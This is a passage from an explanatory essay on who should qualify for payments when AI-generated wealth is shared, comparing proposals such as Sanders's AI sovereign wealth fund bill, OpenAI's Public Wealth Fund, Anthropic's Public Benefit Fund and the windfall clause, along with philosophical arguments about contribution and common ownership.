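# Who counts as a beneficiary when AI-generated wealth is shared

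## What is being shared and who might be paid

Plans to share AI wealth would move part of what AI companies earn to people who do not own those companies. Some would use taxes, and others would use public ownership of shares or promises that the companies make in advance. Each plan needs an eligibility rule that sets out who may receive a payment and how they prove they qualify. The rule might cover a country's citizens, everyone who lives there, or people anywhere in the world. If the total is fixed, covering more people leaves less for each.

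Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that AI companies "have begun sketching plans to share their wealth with the public". At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, were preparing to list on the stock market. Part of the worry behind these plans is displacement, meaning the loss of a job or earnings because AI does the work. But Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that even if plenty of well-paying jobs survive, a larger share of all income may go to the owners of investments instead of to wages, which would increase inequality.

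### How the money would reach a person

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a defined group, with no income test or work requirement. A government collects taxes and pays the group's members directly. In *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Knight (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggesting that governments could fund a UBI by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax.

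A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns on behalf of a public. In a typical fund, as Schena (2026) describes it in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, professional investors manage the money or shares put in, and the law sets when and why money may be taken out. A fund that held AI shares would earn money when the companies paid dividends or when it sold stock. Individuals would receive none of that money unless the law required it. The US government already holds stakes in firms such as Intel, and Schena notes that the income returns to the government with no use fixed beforehand.

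An AI dividend is a regular payment to individuals out of the profits, shares or taxes of AI companies. It most closely resembles a resource dividend, which is paid from oil, mineral or similar public revenue. Alaska's fund has paid one to the state's residents since 1982. One proposal for sharing AI wealth is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in June 2026. According to its summary, the largest AI companies would surrender half their stock to a public fund, which would pay 5 percent of its value to the Treasury every year. The Treasury would spend that money on direct payments and on things like health care and housing.

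A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. It needs no government involvement, at least at first. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) puts "extremely large" at around 1 percent of world economic output and sketches a sliding scale that works like income-tax brackets. A company would give nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the slice between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the slice between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

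In their illustration, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion (0.1 percent of world output), about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion. Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profits were roughly 0.06 percent of world output.

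The company would hand this money to a separate body, and O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three versions of it. One is a panel of experts that makes grants to projects for human welfare. Another funds teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. The third, the Windfall Trust, is the only one whose direct beneficiaries are individuals. It would include every living person, or perhaps every living adult, though the trustees might invest some of the money for later beneficiaries.

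Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing as ways to spread revenue if unemployment becomes extreme. Mechanisms like these can be combined, since a windfall clause provides money, a sovereign wealth fund holds it, and a UBI pays it out. Whichever combination a government or company picks, it still has to decide who receives the money.

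### Universal within which group?

A universal payment is always universal within some group. Trammell and Ho describe a UBI, as is usual, as the government paying everyone cash. But somebody has to decide whether "everyone" means the people in the government's territory or its citizens.

Recent descriptions of who would benefit vary a lot. OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund with a stake for "every citizen", according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Payments under Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill would go to "everyone in America" according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but to "taxpayers" according to Roll Call (2026). Elon Musk has promised one share of SpaceX "to every kid in America", as quoted in The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*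 (2026).

Those phrases refer to different groups of people. A citizen who has moved to Portugal is still a citizen but is not in America. A five-year-old in Ohio is in America and probably pays no income tax, while many foreigners who work there do. Probably no one intended all these differences, but an office sending out payments would have to apply them.

The choice of instrument influences who benefits but doesn't determine it. O'Keefe and colleagues say that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them. They treat a global scope as the sensible default for a windfall clause, because many of the problems AI poses are global. But a parliament can vote to give money to foreigners, and a company can give everything to one town.

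Sharing the wealth globally also leaves open how to divide it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether every state or every person should get an equal share, and whether poorer states should get more or get it sooner. Equal shares per state would give each Icelander thousands of times as much as each Indian.

For now, most of the detailed plans are national. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Byrne (2026) argues for a National AI Dividend Fund. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's paper deals mostly with the United States but adds that the solutions "must ultimately be global".

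### Seven people who might ask for a share

Suppose the United States sets up an AI dividend. These people show where a rule could draw its line:

- A citizen at home: a bus driver who was born in Ohio and still lives there.
- A citizen abroad: a teacher, also from Ohio, who has lived in Portugal for nine years.
- A permanent resident: a nurse from the Philippines who has spent six years in Houston on a green card, the US permit to live and work in the country indefinitely.
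- A temporary worker: a Mexican fruit picker who comes to Washington state on a seasonal visa for seven months of each year.
- An unauthorized migrant: a Honduran roofer who has lived in Atlanta for fifteen years without permission to stay, and whose two children are US citizens.
- A worker abroad whom AI has displaced: a call-center agent in Manila who lost her job when an American client switched to an AI system.
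- A poor person abroad whom AI has not touched: a farmer in Malawi who grows maize for her family and has never had a job that software could take.

Almost any national plan for adults would pay the bus driver. Everyone else on the list is open to argument.

AI may also affect the farmer described as "not touched." O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could make it harder for poorer countries to develop through industry and cheap labor. If that happens, the farmer's children may miss out on factory jobs that are never created, and it is hard to see how anyone would document that loss.

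### Owning a fund, collecting cash from it and using its services

A public "stake" in AI can mean owning a fund, getting money from it or benefiting from what it pays for. These can involve quite different groups, but people often talk about them as if they were the same thing.

Ownership involves both legal title and votes. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control each gives people over capital. Under a UBI, citizens influence companies only through the governments they elect. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder. Under what Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital, individuals hold the shares themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved toward ownership. Knight reports that Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough.

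The argument for ownership is that a UBI may not last once the state no longer needs its citizens' labor. Trammell and Ho take this concern seriously but think it may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labor they do not value highly. The concern is greater for non-citizens. If voting is the only way recipients can protect their payments, the nurse in Houston cannot protect hers, because green-card holders cannot vote in federal elections.

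A person can own a share without receiving any money from it. A child with one SpaceX share, for example, gets no cash until the company pays a dividend or someone sells the share. People can also receive money from a fund without owning any part of it. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund it will wholly own, which might make "direct distributions to specific populations".

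A one-time gift of shares goes only to people who qualify on a particular day, so a family that immigrates a year later gets nothing, and a recipient who emigrates can keep the shares. With a yearly payment, officials have to decide every year who qualifies.

Public services reach a different set of people than cash does. Trammell and Ho contrast Alaska's fund, which pays dividends, with Norway's, which supports public services. If an AI fund paid for roads and schools, the roofer would drive on the roads and his children would attend the schools, even if the rule for cash excluded him. The teacher in Portugal could easily receive a bank transfer but would have no use for a clinic in Ohio. Some services, especially health insurance, have their own status tests. Still, a government that shifts money from dividends to services changes who benefits, even if it doesn't change the definition of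 a beneficiary.

The two uses also compete for the same money. Sanders's office values the proposed fund at $7 trillion, so 5 percent would be $350 billion a year. A payment of $1,000 to everyone in America would use up nearly all of that amount.

Some people will profit from AI shares without any new eligibility rule. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans are likely to gain long before any of the proposed public funds exist. Those plans serve public employees and retirees, whose eligibility has nothing to do with AI.

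### Citizenship, legal status, residence and presence

Citizenship is membership of a state, and people normally keep it when they move abroad. A non-citizen's legal status is the state's permission to stay, which may be permanent, temporary or missing. Residence means having one's home and daily life in a place, and residence tests are usually based on days present or intent to stay. Presence means being there on a given day, so it includes tourists and excludes residents on vacation abroad.

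For a US payment, the seven people compare as follows.

| Person | Citizen | Permission to stay | Resident | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver in Ohio | Yes | Needs none | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher in Portugal | Yes | Needs none | No | No |
| Nurse in Houston | No | Permanent | Yes | Yes |
| Fruit picker in Washington state | No | Seasonal | Depends on the test | Seven months a year |
| Roofer in Atlanta | No | None | In fact yes, though a law may disagree | Yes |
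| Call-center agent in Manila | No | None | No | No |
| Farmer in Malawi | No | None | No | No |

A citizenship rule would pay the teacher but not the nurse, and a residence rule would do the opposite. The fruit picker's eligibility would depend on how many days of residence the rule required. The roofer's fifteen years in Atlanta would help him only if the rule were based on residence and did not require permission to live there.

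The call-center agent and the farmer have identical rows, so these four facts don't distinguish them, and a rule that requires any one of the facts would pay neither woman. Paying the agent but not the farmer, or paying the farmer first, requires a different kind of reason, such as the harm AI did to the agent or the farmer's poverty.

### The decisions in order

That reason is the ground of the claim: why a person is owed a share at all. It comes early because most of the later choices depend on it, although a drafter who dislikes where it leads may well go back and change it. Someone who writes or judges an eligibility rule has to:

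1. Read the current proposals closely enough to see whom their wording would pay.
2. Choose the ground of the claim, which could be contribution, harm, need or membership.
3. Calculate how much each choice of group leaves per person.
4. Choose between citizenship, legal status and residence as the test at home.
5. Set a waiting period, the time a newcomer must live in a place before receiving the full payment.
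6. Decide whether foreign workers displaced by AI have a claim.
7. Find a way to get money to people in other countries. Some already arrives as remittances, the money that migrants send to people in their countries of origin.
8. Write the rules on births, departures and proof of identity.
9. Check whether voters would support the rule. One likely source of resistance is welfare chauvinism, political scientists' term for the view that social benefits should go to natives and not to immigrants.

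## Reading current proposals for the people they would pay

A plan for sharing AI wealth can mention its beneficiaries in three places, and the groups named often differ. The first is the stated reason the public has a claim to the money. The second is the headline promise of what voters would get, usually in a press release or summary. The third is the operative text, which an official would have to follow when deciding whether to send a payment.

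In an American bill, the stated reason usually appears in the "findings", a list of statements near the top. Findings create no rights or duties by themselves, although a judge may consult them when a later clause is unclear. To find the eligibility rule, a reader can look for the clause that spends the money and check whether the bill defines the word used there for the recipients. If it doesn't, the reader can check who has the power to define it. Campaign memos and company policy papers have no legal force, so at most they show what someone intends.

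### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is a complete draft law with both findings and a spending clause. The findings begin with the principle that when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it. The second finding is that AI is a public resource because its value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations. The third is that a few oligarchs have essentially stolen the creative work of "hundreds of millions of people". (Sanders said "tens of millions" in his office's press release.) The fourth is that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity".

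Later findings concern narrower groups. One describes the dividends that Alaska pays to Alaskans, and another lists industry support for giving "the American people" a seat at the table. Of the three industry proposals in that list, OpenAI's is for "every citizen", while the words quoted from Anthropic mention no group. Elon Musk's is for a "universal HIGH INCOME" that the federal government would pay by check, but "universal" leaves open who would receive it.

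The spending clause, which would become section 9512(d)(2) of the US tax code, covers two groups in one sentence. Money from the fund must provide "direct payments to the American people" and ensure a decent standard of living, through things such as health care, education and housing, for "every man, woman and child in the United States".

The wording about living standards covers people according to where they live. It includes the nurse in Houston, the roofer in Atlanta and his children, but not the teacher in Portugal. It probably includes the fruit picker during the months he spends in Washington state. It may not include the roughly three million people in Puerto Rico, nearly all of them US citizens, because the tax code's geographical definition of "United States" normally covers only the fifty states and the District of Columbia. Their exclusion would probably be an unintended result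 of placing the clause in the tax code, and Congress or a court could prevent it by choosing a broader reading.

"The American people" is harder to define. Politicians use the phrase to mean citizens or, loosely, everyone who lives in the country. The broad meaning has some legal support. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court read "the people" in the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, as the members of a national community and others with a sufficient connection to the country. The nurse would easily fit that description, and the roofer could argue that fifteen years in Atlanta is a sufficient connection. But the case did not concern payments, and Congress could write a law that limits a dividend to citizens.

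The bill doesn't define either phrase, though its 38 pages define plenty of other terms. A company falls under the tax if its AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. One test for an AI data center involves the kilowatts delivered to a single server rack. The bill also has something like a residence test for AI companies that move abroad to escape the tax. Officials would check where the senior managers work and whether at least 25 percent of the employees, payroll, assets or income is in the United States. The bill has no such test for people, and no rule on a recipient's citizenship, immigration status, age, length of stay or proof of identity.

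The law behind the first pandemic checks in 2020 is an example of how to define beneficiaries. It limited payments to an "eligible individual", which excluded nonresident aliens (roughly, foreigners who fail the tax code's tests of residence) and anyone another taxpayer could claim as a dependent. It also required a Social Security number. People can disagree with each of these rules, but they are specific enough for an office to apply.

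Sanders's bill leaves such choices to Congress. Payments would happen "as provided in appropriations Act or law" and "in such manner as Congress may provide". The bill only authorizes the yearly 5 percent, so no money would move until Congress passed a separate appropriation. Congress could pay citizens one year and residents the next, or spend everything on hospitals and send no checks. Someone who received nothing would struggle to show that the act entitled them to anything.

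The bill also gives its new Independent Commission for Democratic AI no power to choose recipients. The commission's seven members would manage the fund and vote its shares, with seats for people who know about labor, pension funds, AI, privacy and national security.

Reporters had no definition of who would be paid, so they supplied their own. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2026) described yearly checks to "every American", while McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, wrote that the money would go to "everyone in the US". Both are reasonable guesses. According to the press release, the fund "could" provide cash at the start, with guarantees of health care, education and housing to follow if the companies keep growing.

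The bill had no number when Sanders released it on June 18, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Bills that have not been enacted expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Sanders would probably have to introduce it again. The general idea has support elsewhere. Roll Call quotes President Trump as saying that "pieces could be given to the American public". That phrase would need defining as much as Sanders's does.

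### A worldwide reason and a national payout

The bill's findings cover the work of a songwriter in Lagos or a programmer in Kraków, but neither would get anything under its spending clause. A newborn in Ohio would probably qualify, despite having written nothing.

Separating money from control is one way to reconcile the findings with the payout. Sanders said in the press release that the American people must be able to slow AI down and "make sure that AI benefits humanity". On this reading, Americans own the shares and receive the money, and everyone else gains from AI that is safer and less concentrated in a few hands. The bill partly supports this reading, since the commission would have to promote public safety when it managed the fund. But the fourth finding is specifically about wealth, and the songwriter wouldn't get any just because the companies behaved better.

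Another defense is that each country should look after its own people, so that humanity benefits once every country has a fund. This works badly for a tax on stock. If the Philippines copied Sanders's law, it would have little way to collect from a company in California. Even if the company cooperated, two governments that each took half its stock would own all of it, leaving nothing for a third. A tax on the use of AI is easier to copy, because each country can tax use within its borders.

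Anyone outside the United States who wants a share can now quote the bill's own argument. The findings may be mostly rhetoric, since talk of humanity sounds generous and the senator behind the bill answers to voters in Vermont, but that doesn't help the drafter much against such a claim.

A drafter could make the reason and the payout match either by narrowing the reason, for example by resting the claim on research that American taxpayers funded, or by widening the payout to reserve part of the yearly 5 percent for people abroad. Under the current text the money "shall be used" for the two American purposes, so Congress would probably have to change the law before it could send any to the call-center agent in Manila or the farmer in Malawi. Which change is better depends on whether humanity's contribution to AI is a sound basis for a claim.

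### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI's proposal has a similar gap, though in a much looser document. The web page presenting the company's April 2026 policy ideas, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), gives the aim as "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone". But the proposed Public Wealth Fund would give a stake to "every citizen", and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", in the passage that Noema quotes.

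Read literally, that covers the bus driver in Ohio and the teacher in Portugal and leaves out the nurse. It also covers children who are citizens. But company policy papers often use "citizen" to mean any member of the public, and OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so it would be a mistake to read the word as a legal term. The passage does show that OpenAI was concerned about the exclusion of citizens who own no stocks. It specifies people "not invested in financial markets" and promises returns regardless of "starting wealth or access to capital", but doesn't mention migrants.

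The word "could" also matters, because a fund that gave every citizen a stake and reinvested all its returns would fit the description without paying anyone.

Who benefits also depends on which country's citizens a fund covers. If every country set up its own fund, the call-center agent would have a stake in a Philippine one, which would need money to buy AI shares. The Decoder notes that the paper leaves the financing to policymakers and AI companies, but the Philippines has no large AI companies for its government to negotiate with. A poor country could therefore adopt the policy exactly as written and have very little to distribute.

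By December 2026 OpenAI had funded related research but had not added an eligibility rule to the plan. It received more than 400 responses to the paper, and in August it announced grants to 14 independent projects, with $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes several projects on related questions. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, will study how gains from AI are spread across workers, regions and countries in Europe. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, will design a prototype of "livelihood insurance" triggered by broad changes in an occupation. None of the 14 project summaries includes working out whom a Public Wealth Fund should pay. The projects run for six months, and OpenAI expects to report results in 2027.

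### Alex Bores's AI dividend

Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on the safety of advanced AI, proposed an AI dividend while running for the US House of Representatives. The plan's rationale and its payments are both national. According to the policy memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, the American people have a stake in the gains if AI raises productivity and concentrates wealth. The program would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", and the payments would go to Americans. Some of the money would also fund job training, education and government oversight of AI.

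Bores's dividend would pay Americans in general once enough workers had lost their jobs. He compares the plan to fire insurance, but a fire policy pays the household whose home burned down. Under Bores's plan, a bus driver could receive a check because software had replaced accountants, and Axios mentions no larger payment for the accountants. One argument for this design is that officials would not have to prove why each person lost a job. But it also makes the plan look less like insurance and more like a UBI that starts only in an emergency.

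A government running this program would have to decide whose job losses count before it decided whom to pay. "American workers" might mean citizens who work, or anyone who works in the United States. If AI replaced 100,000 people on temporary visas, an agency that counted only citizens would record no displacement, and the dividend might never begin. The government would also have to set a numerical threshold for "meaningfully", which could be based on the unemployment rate, a fall in wages, or losses in particular occupations.

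The Manila call-center agent's lost job wouldn't help trigger the program, and she wouldn't receive payments because she isn't American. Yet the money her former client saved by switching to AI is part of the productivity gain the memo proposes to share.

The proposal is a campaign memo and has no legal force. The funding sources Bores suggests include a modest tax on AI use (a "token tax"), public stakes in leading AI companies, and changes to existing tax rules that reward replacing workers. Axios acknowledged that both his candidacy and his dividend might fail.

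### Plans that name a group in the title

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of AI progress, called its July 2026 proposal a "citizen's dividend". That title is weaker evidence than it looks that only citizens would be paid. In Britain, "citizen's income" has long been another term for a UBI, and people who favor one often mean to pay legal residents, whatever their citizenship. A reader who read only the title could easily get the nurse's position wrong.

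"National" has the same weakness. Liam Byrne's proposed National AI Dividend Fund would belong to the United Kingdom, where the borderline cases differ from the American ones. Irish citizens can live and work in Britain without permission, so a rule based on immigration permits could accidentally exclude them. Many people in Hong Kong are British Nationals (Overseas), a form of British nationality that doesn't by itself include the right to live in Britain. They would qualify for a payment to "British nationals" but not for one to "British citizens". Anyone adapting Sanders's wording for Britain would have to deal with both groups.

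### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's plan has come closest to having money to give away, but it names no group of recipients. Anthropic announced the fund on October 18. Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive support from it.

By November 19 the company had transferred the promised 5 percent of its shares and named the people who would run the fund. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's final prospectus, puts the transfer at about 847 million shares. They were worth roughly $70 billion at the initial public offering price of $83. For now Anthropic's board decides where any money goes. Once the board has approved rules for governing the fund, four managers will take over that decision: Dario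 Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei, another co-founder, Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah chairs the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors and also leads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on health care in low- and middle-income countries. This is only a guess from his résumé, but his appointment might make payments in poorer countries more likely.

Anthropic's legal purpose is broad. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to the same filing, the company must also weigh the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct. That could include the call-center agent, if Anthropic's system replaced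 her. But it gives her no claim. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to an individual merely because she belongs to the public it is meant to benefit.

The fund's possible uses are narrower than its purpose. Besides payments to "specific populations", Anthropic mentioned large donations to traditional nonprofits, and it gave AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem the fund might address. A "specific population" could be laid-off office workers in one American county, farmers in Malawi, or everyone under 18 in Kenya. The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) summarized the beneficiaries as nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact. Anthropic set the fund up as a limited liability company instead of a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between forms of giving.

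That flexibility is an advantage because Anthropic's fund could pay foreigners next year if its managers wanted to, while a government fund will find that politically hard. But the managers could also pay nobody directly and give everything to universities, and the people affected have no vote. The company has promised more detail on governance in the coming months, and an eligibility rule would naturally belong there.

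### Plans that would pay people worldwide

The windfall clause that O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in 2020 is a precursor to Anthropic's fund, in that both increase the public's share as a company succeeds. A windfall clause would oblige the company to pay. Anthropic's board may add up to 2 percent of the company's shares each time the stock rises by half, starting at $124.50, but it decides each time whether to do so, according to 日本時事新聞. The closing price must also be above the mark on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days.

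Like Sanders's bill, the 2020 proposal has an exact formula for what a company owes but settles little about who gets the money. Even for the Windfall Trust, the version meant to benefit individuals directly, its designers hadn't decided whether to include children. That choice matters a lot for distribution between countries. About half of Malawi's population is under 18, so an adults-only rule would cut the farmer's household to one or two payments while barely affecting a retired couple in Japan.

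The Windfall Trust now works on these problems, and its concerns include the idea of a global dividend. It is one of the 14 groups that received OpenAI grants, and OpenAI describes a plan for working groups in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. A separate International Working Group will deal with economic preparation and coordination between countries. No regional group covers Africa or Asia, where the farmer and the call-center agent live. OpenAI is paying for research and public summaries of the groups' conclusions, but not for a payment system or a list of recipients.

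Equal Right, which campaigns for a basic income for everyone in the world, has proposed a Global AI Commons Fund. A worldwide plan like this avoids the argument over the nurse and the teacher, because both would qualify wherever they lived. It still needs a rule about children, a way to identify people without papers, and a decision about what happens when a government refuses to let the money in. These questions are easy to overlook because a promise to pay "everyone" can seem to have answered them already.

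The table compares the five plans whose wording is specific enough to set side by side.

| Proposal | Reason offered | Group named | Groups left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* | AI's value comes from humanity's collective knowledge | "The American people" for cash; everyone "in the United States" for a decent living standard | For cash: citizens abroad, green-card holders, temporary workers, unauthorized migrants. For living standards: people in Puerto Rico |
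| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | People should share directly in growth from AI | "Every citizen" | Citizens abroad; non-citizen residents, if "citizen" is meant loosely; people in countries without AI companies |
| Bores's AI dividend | Insurance against job losses among American workers | Americans | Non-citizen residents; citizens abroad; foreign workers in the US, both as recipients and in the count that triggers payments |
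| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | The long-term benefit of humanity, with harm to workers as an example | None; "specific populations" are a possibility | Everyone |
| Windfall Trust, as sketched in 2020 | The problems AI poses are global | Every living person, or perhaps every living adult | Children; later generations; whether poorer countries get more or get it sooner |

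## Choosing the reason why anyone has a claim

Sanders's bill pays only Americans for humanity's contribution. Whether that is wrong depends on what a reason of this kind can support. In *Humanity's Collective Ownership of the Earth and Immigration*, Risse defines "grounds" as the properties of people that make particular principles of justice apply to them. Such properties could include having written a book used to train a model, losing a job, being poor or belonging to a state. Everyone who has the property has the claim, so choosing a ground largely determines who is in the group. But people who agree on a ground often disagree about a later step and so pay different people.

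Four people make useful tests, partly because they are hard to satisfy all at once:

- A newborn citizen in Ohio, who has contributed nothing so far and lost nothing.
- The roofer in Atlanta, who has no permission to stay but pays income and payroll taxes.
- A novelist in Lagos, whose books an American company used to train a model.
- The farmer in Malawi, who has no link to AI.

### Contribution to the knowledge behind AI

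Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly worked out this argument in their 2008 book *Unjust Deserts*, when it had nothing to do with AI. Daly, in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an excerpt from the book, begins with economic growth. Americans produce more than twenty times as much per person as they did in 1800, though they are no cleverer and work no harder. The economist Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that technical change, in a broad sense, accounted for nearly 90 percent of productivity growth between 1909 and 1949. (Solow counted as technical change whatever growth extra machinery couldn't explain, so his figure also takes in better schooling and errors of measurement.) The argument then goes roughly like this:

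1. Most of what anyone produces today depends on knowledge that earlier people built up.
2. People deserve income in proportion to what they contribute themselves.
3. So nobody deserves the large part of their income that comes from inherited knowledge.
4. Since no living person created that inheritance, everyone should share its fruits equally, or at least more equally than now.

AI makes the premise about inherited knowledge easier to believe, because AI companies copied the writing itself. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* describes language models as built on the work of billions of people, most of whom "received nothing for their contribution".

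It is less clear who "everyone" is. In *Unjust Deserts*, an interview with Alperovitz and Daly, Lardner raises a question that the investor Warren Buffett likes to ask: how much money would he have if he had been born in Bangladesh? Presumably he would have very little. Bangladesh has the same arithmetic and physics as Nebraska, but Buffett would have lacked American courts, schools, stock markets and customers. The example therefore shows the value of national institutions rather than knowledge, and Americans could reasonably call only the institutions their own. Alperovitz and Daly put both under the word "society" and propose American remedies, such as a 2 percent yearly tax on the wealth of the richest 5 percent of households to pay for federal education grants. Yet they trace Bill Gates's software all the way back to basic arithmetic, and nothing in their premises about knowledge limits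 the argument to one country.

The argument can also support two groups. Contributors added something to the stock of knowledge, and heirs are the people alive now who inherit it. The novelist is a contributor, the roofer might be one if he has ever posted advice about gutters, and the newborn isn't one. All four people are equally heirs.

Alperovitz and Daly's example weakens the case for paying contributors. They say Gates deserves little of his fortune because someone else would have written similar software without him. By the same test, the novelist deserves next to nothing, because the model would work almost exactly as well if the company had left her books out of its training data. The same is true of nearly every other author. The value comes from the whole collection, which favors paying the heirs.

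*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) tries to justify a share for everyone, including fishers, farmers and young children, on the basis of contribution. It concedes that breakthroughs are often concentrated in a few places, but argues that contributions from around the world were clearly essential. Since nobody can trace them in detail, it concludes that spreading the benefits to all is the best practical way to pay contributors what they have earned. That seems a decent reason to pay farmers without checking what each one contributed, but it is a poor reason to pay newborns, because we know they have contributed nothing. The paper also leaves open how much people should get and whether the shares should be equal.

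The best-known objection to paying heirs is that the claim belongs to the dead. Watson (2009), in a review of *Unjust Deserts*, argues that if past society produced today's profits, then past society has the moral claim, and its current members don't. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, also denies that the redistributive conclusion follows from the facts about innovation. Alperovitz and Daly could answer Watson that if the dead can't collect, the shareholders of an AI company haven't earned the money either, and an equal split is the natural starting point when nobody has a special claim. This answer weakens the shareholders' claim more than it supports the heirs'. Unlike a house, knowledge can be used by one person without leaving less for others, so a critic can say that everyone already has their share of the inheritance and is free to use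 it. One reply is that training a large model costs billions of dollars, so in practice very few people are free to use it.

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) raises another possible defense of the companies, that AI gives back to the commons as well as taking from it. An AI company would then resemble a fertilizer company, selling something that makes everyone else more productive. That would reduce what the companies owe people but not eliminate it, and the reduction would be largest for those who can afford the product.

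So far the companies have paid contributors very little. The same paper puts the total in the low billions of dollars, most of it from the $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors. The settlement also shows how legal definitions narrow the group. It compensated for pirated copies, not for training, and covered only books with a timely US copyright registration. A novelist in Lagos whose publisher never registered her books in the US would have received nothing. International agreements about genetic resources have a similar record. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) notes that poorer countries usually fail to get the medical products that researchers elsewhere develop from their samples.

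Someone could accept the whole argument and still not conclude that people should receive cash. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) starts from the same premise about public knowledge and concludes that people should have access to AI, much as they have access to public libraries. The novelist might find that access useful, but the farmer would probably prefer cash if she has no electricity.

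### Common ownership of natural resources

A much older argument starts from the fact that nobody made the earth. In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, the pamphleteer Thomas Paine called the earth "the common property of the human race". He argued that people who farm land own the improvements they make but owe everyone else a "ground-rent" for the land itself. He wanted to collect this rent from estates when their owners died and use it to pay every person, rich or poor, £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50.

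Paine said his principle was general and not meant for any one country, but he proposed a national fund. He didn't defend limiting the fund to one country. The reason was probably just practical, since a government could tax estates at home but nobody could tax them worldwide.

Two modern philosophers would share resource wealth across national borders, but they disagree about who should receive it. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, would have all owners of natural resources pay the value of what they own into a fund, ultimately a global one. Everyone in the world would have a right to an equal portion, either as a basic income or as a lump sum. Pogge (1999), in *A Global Resources Dividend*, would let governments keep control of their oil and minerals but make them share a small part of the value of whatever they used or sold. The global poor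 would be the only intended beneficiaries. He estimated that a dividend of 1 percent of world output would raise about $300 billion a year, or $250 for each person in the poorest fifth of humanity.

A retired dentist in Ohio would therefore get a check from Steiner's fund and nothing from Pogge's. *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (2011) compares the two plans and draws the same contrast between equal distribution and eradicating poverty. The plans differ because Steiner asks what each person's fair share of nature is worth, while Pogge asks whom the rich have shut out without compensation. Risse asks for less than either, because on his view common ownership requires only that everyone can use the earth's resources to meet their basic needs, or lives under a property system that lets them do so.

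These arguments concern natural resources (land, oil and minerals), but people made AI. Paine thought this difference decisive, writing that equality in "artificial or acquired property" is impossible because everyone would have to have contributed in the same proportion. Steiner likewise holds that people own what their labor makes, provided they acquired the materials justly.

One reply is to charge AI companies only for the natural resources they use, such as the land under data centers, the metals in chips and the cooling water, and for the pollution from power plants. Pogge's dividend would already cover much of this. But the charge would probably come to a small fraction of AI profits.

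A bolder reply treats inherited knowledge as if it were land. Nobody born today did anything to create either, so why should people share only one of them? Risse considers this objection through two babies born on the same day, Nazaire in Haiti and Nicholas in the United States. He accepts that they have equal claims to natural resources. But he argues that they have different claims to what societies have made, for three reasons:

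- Made things are somebody's accomplishment, and children get their claims to them through parents and communities, who already have claims of their own.
- Societies have to maintain the skills and institutions that produce wealth. Nicholas will grow up to help maintain America's, and Nazaire won't.
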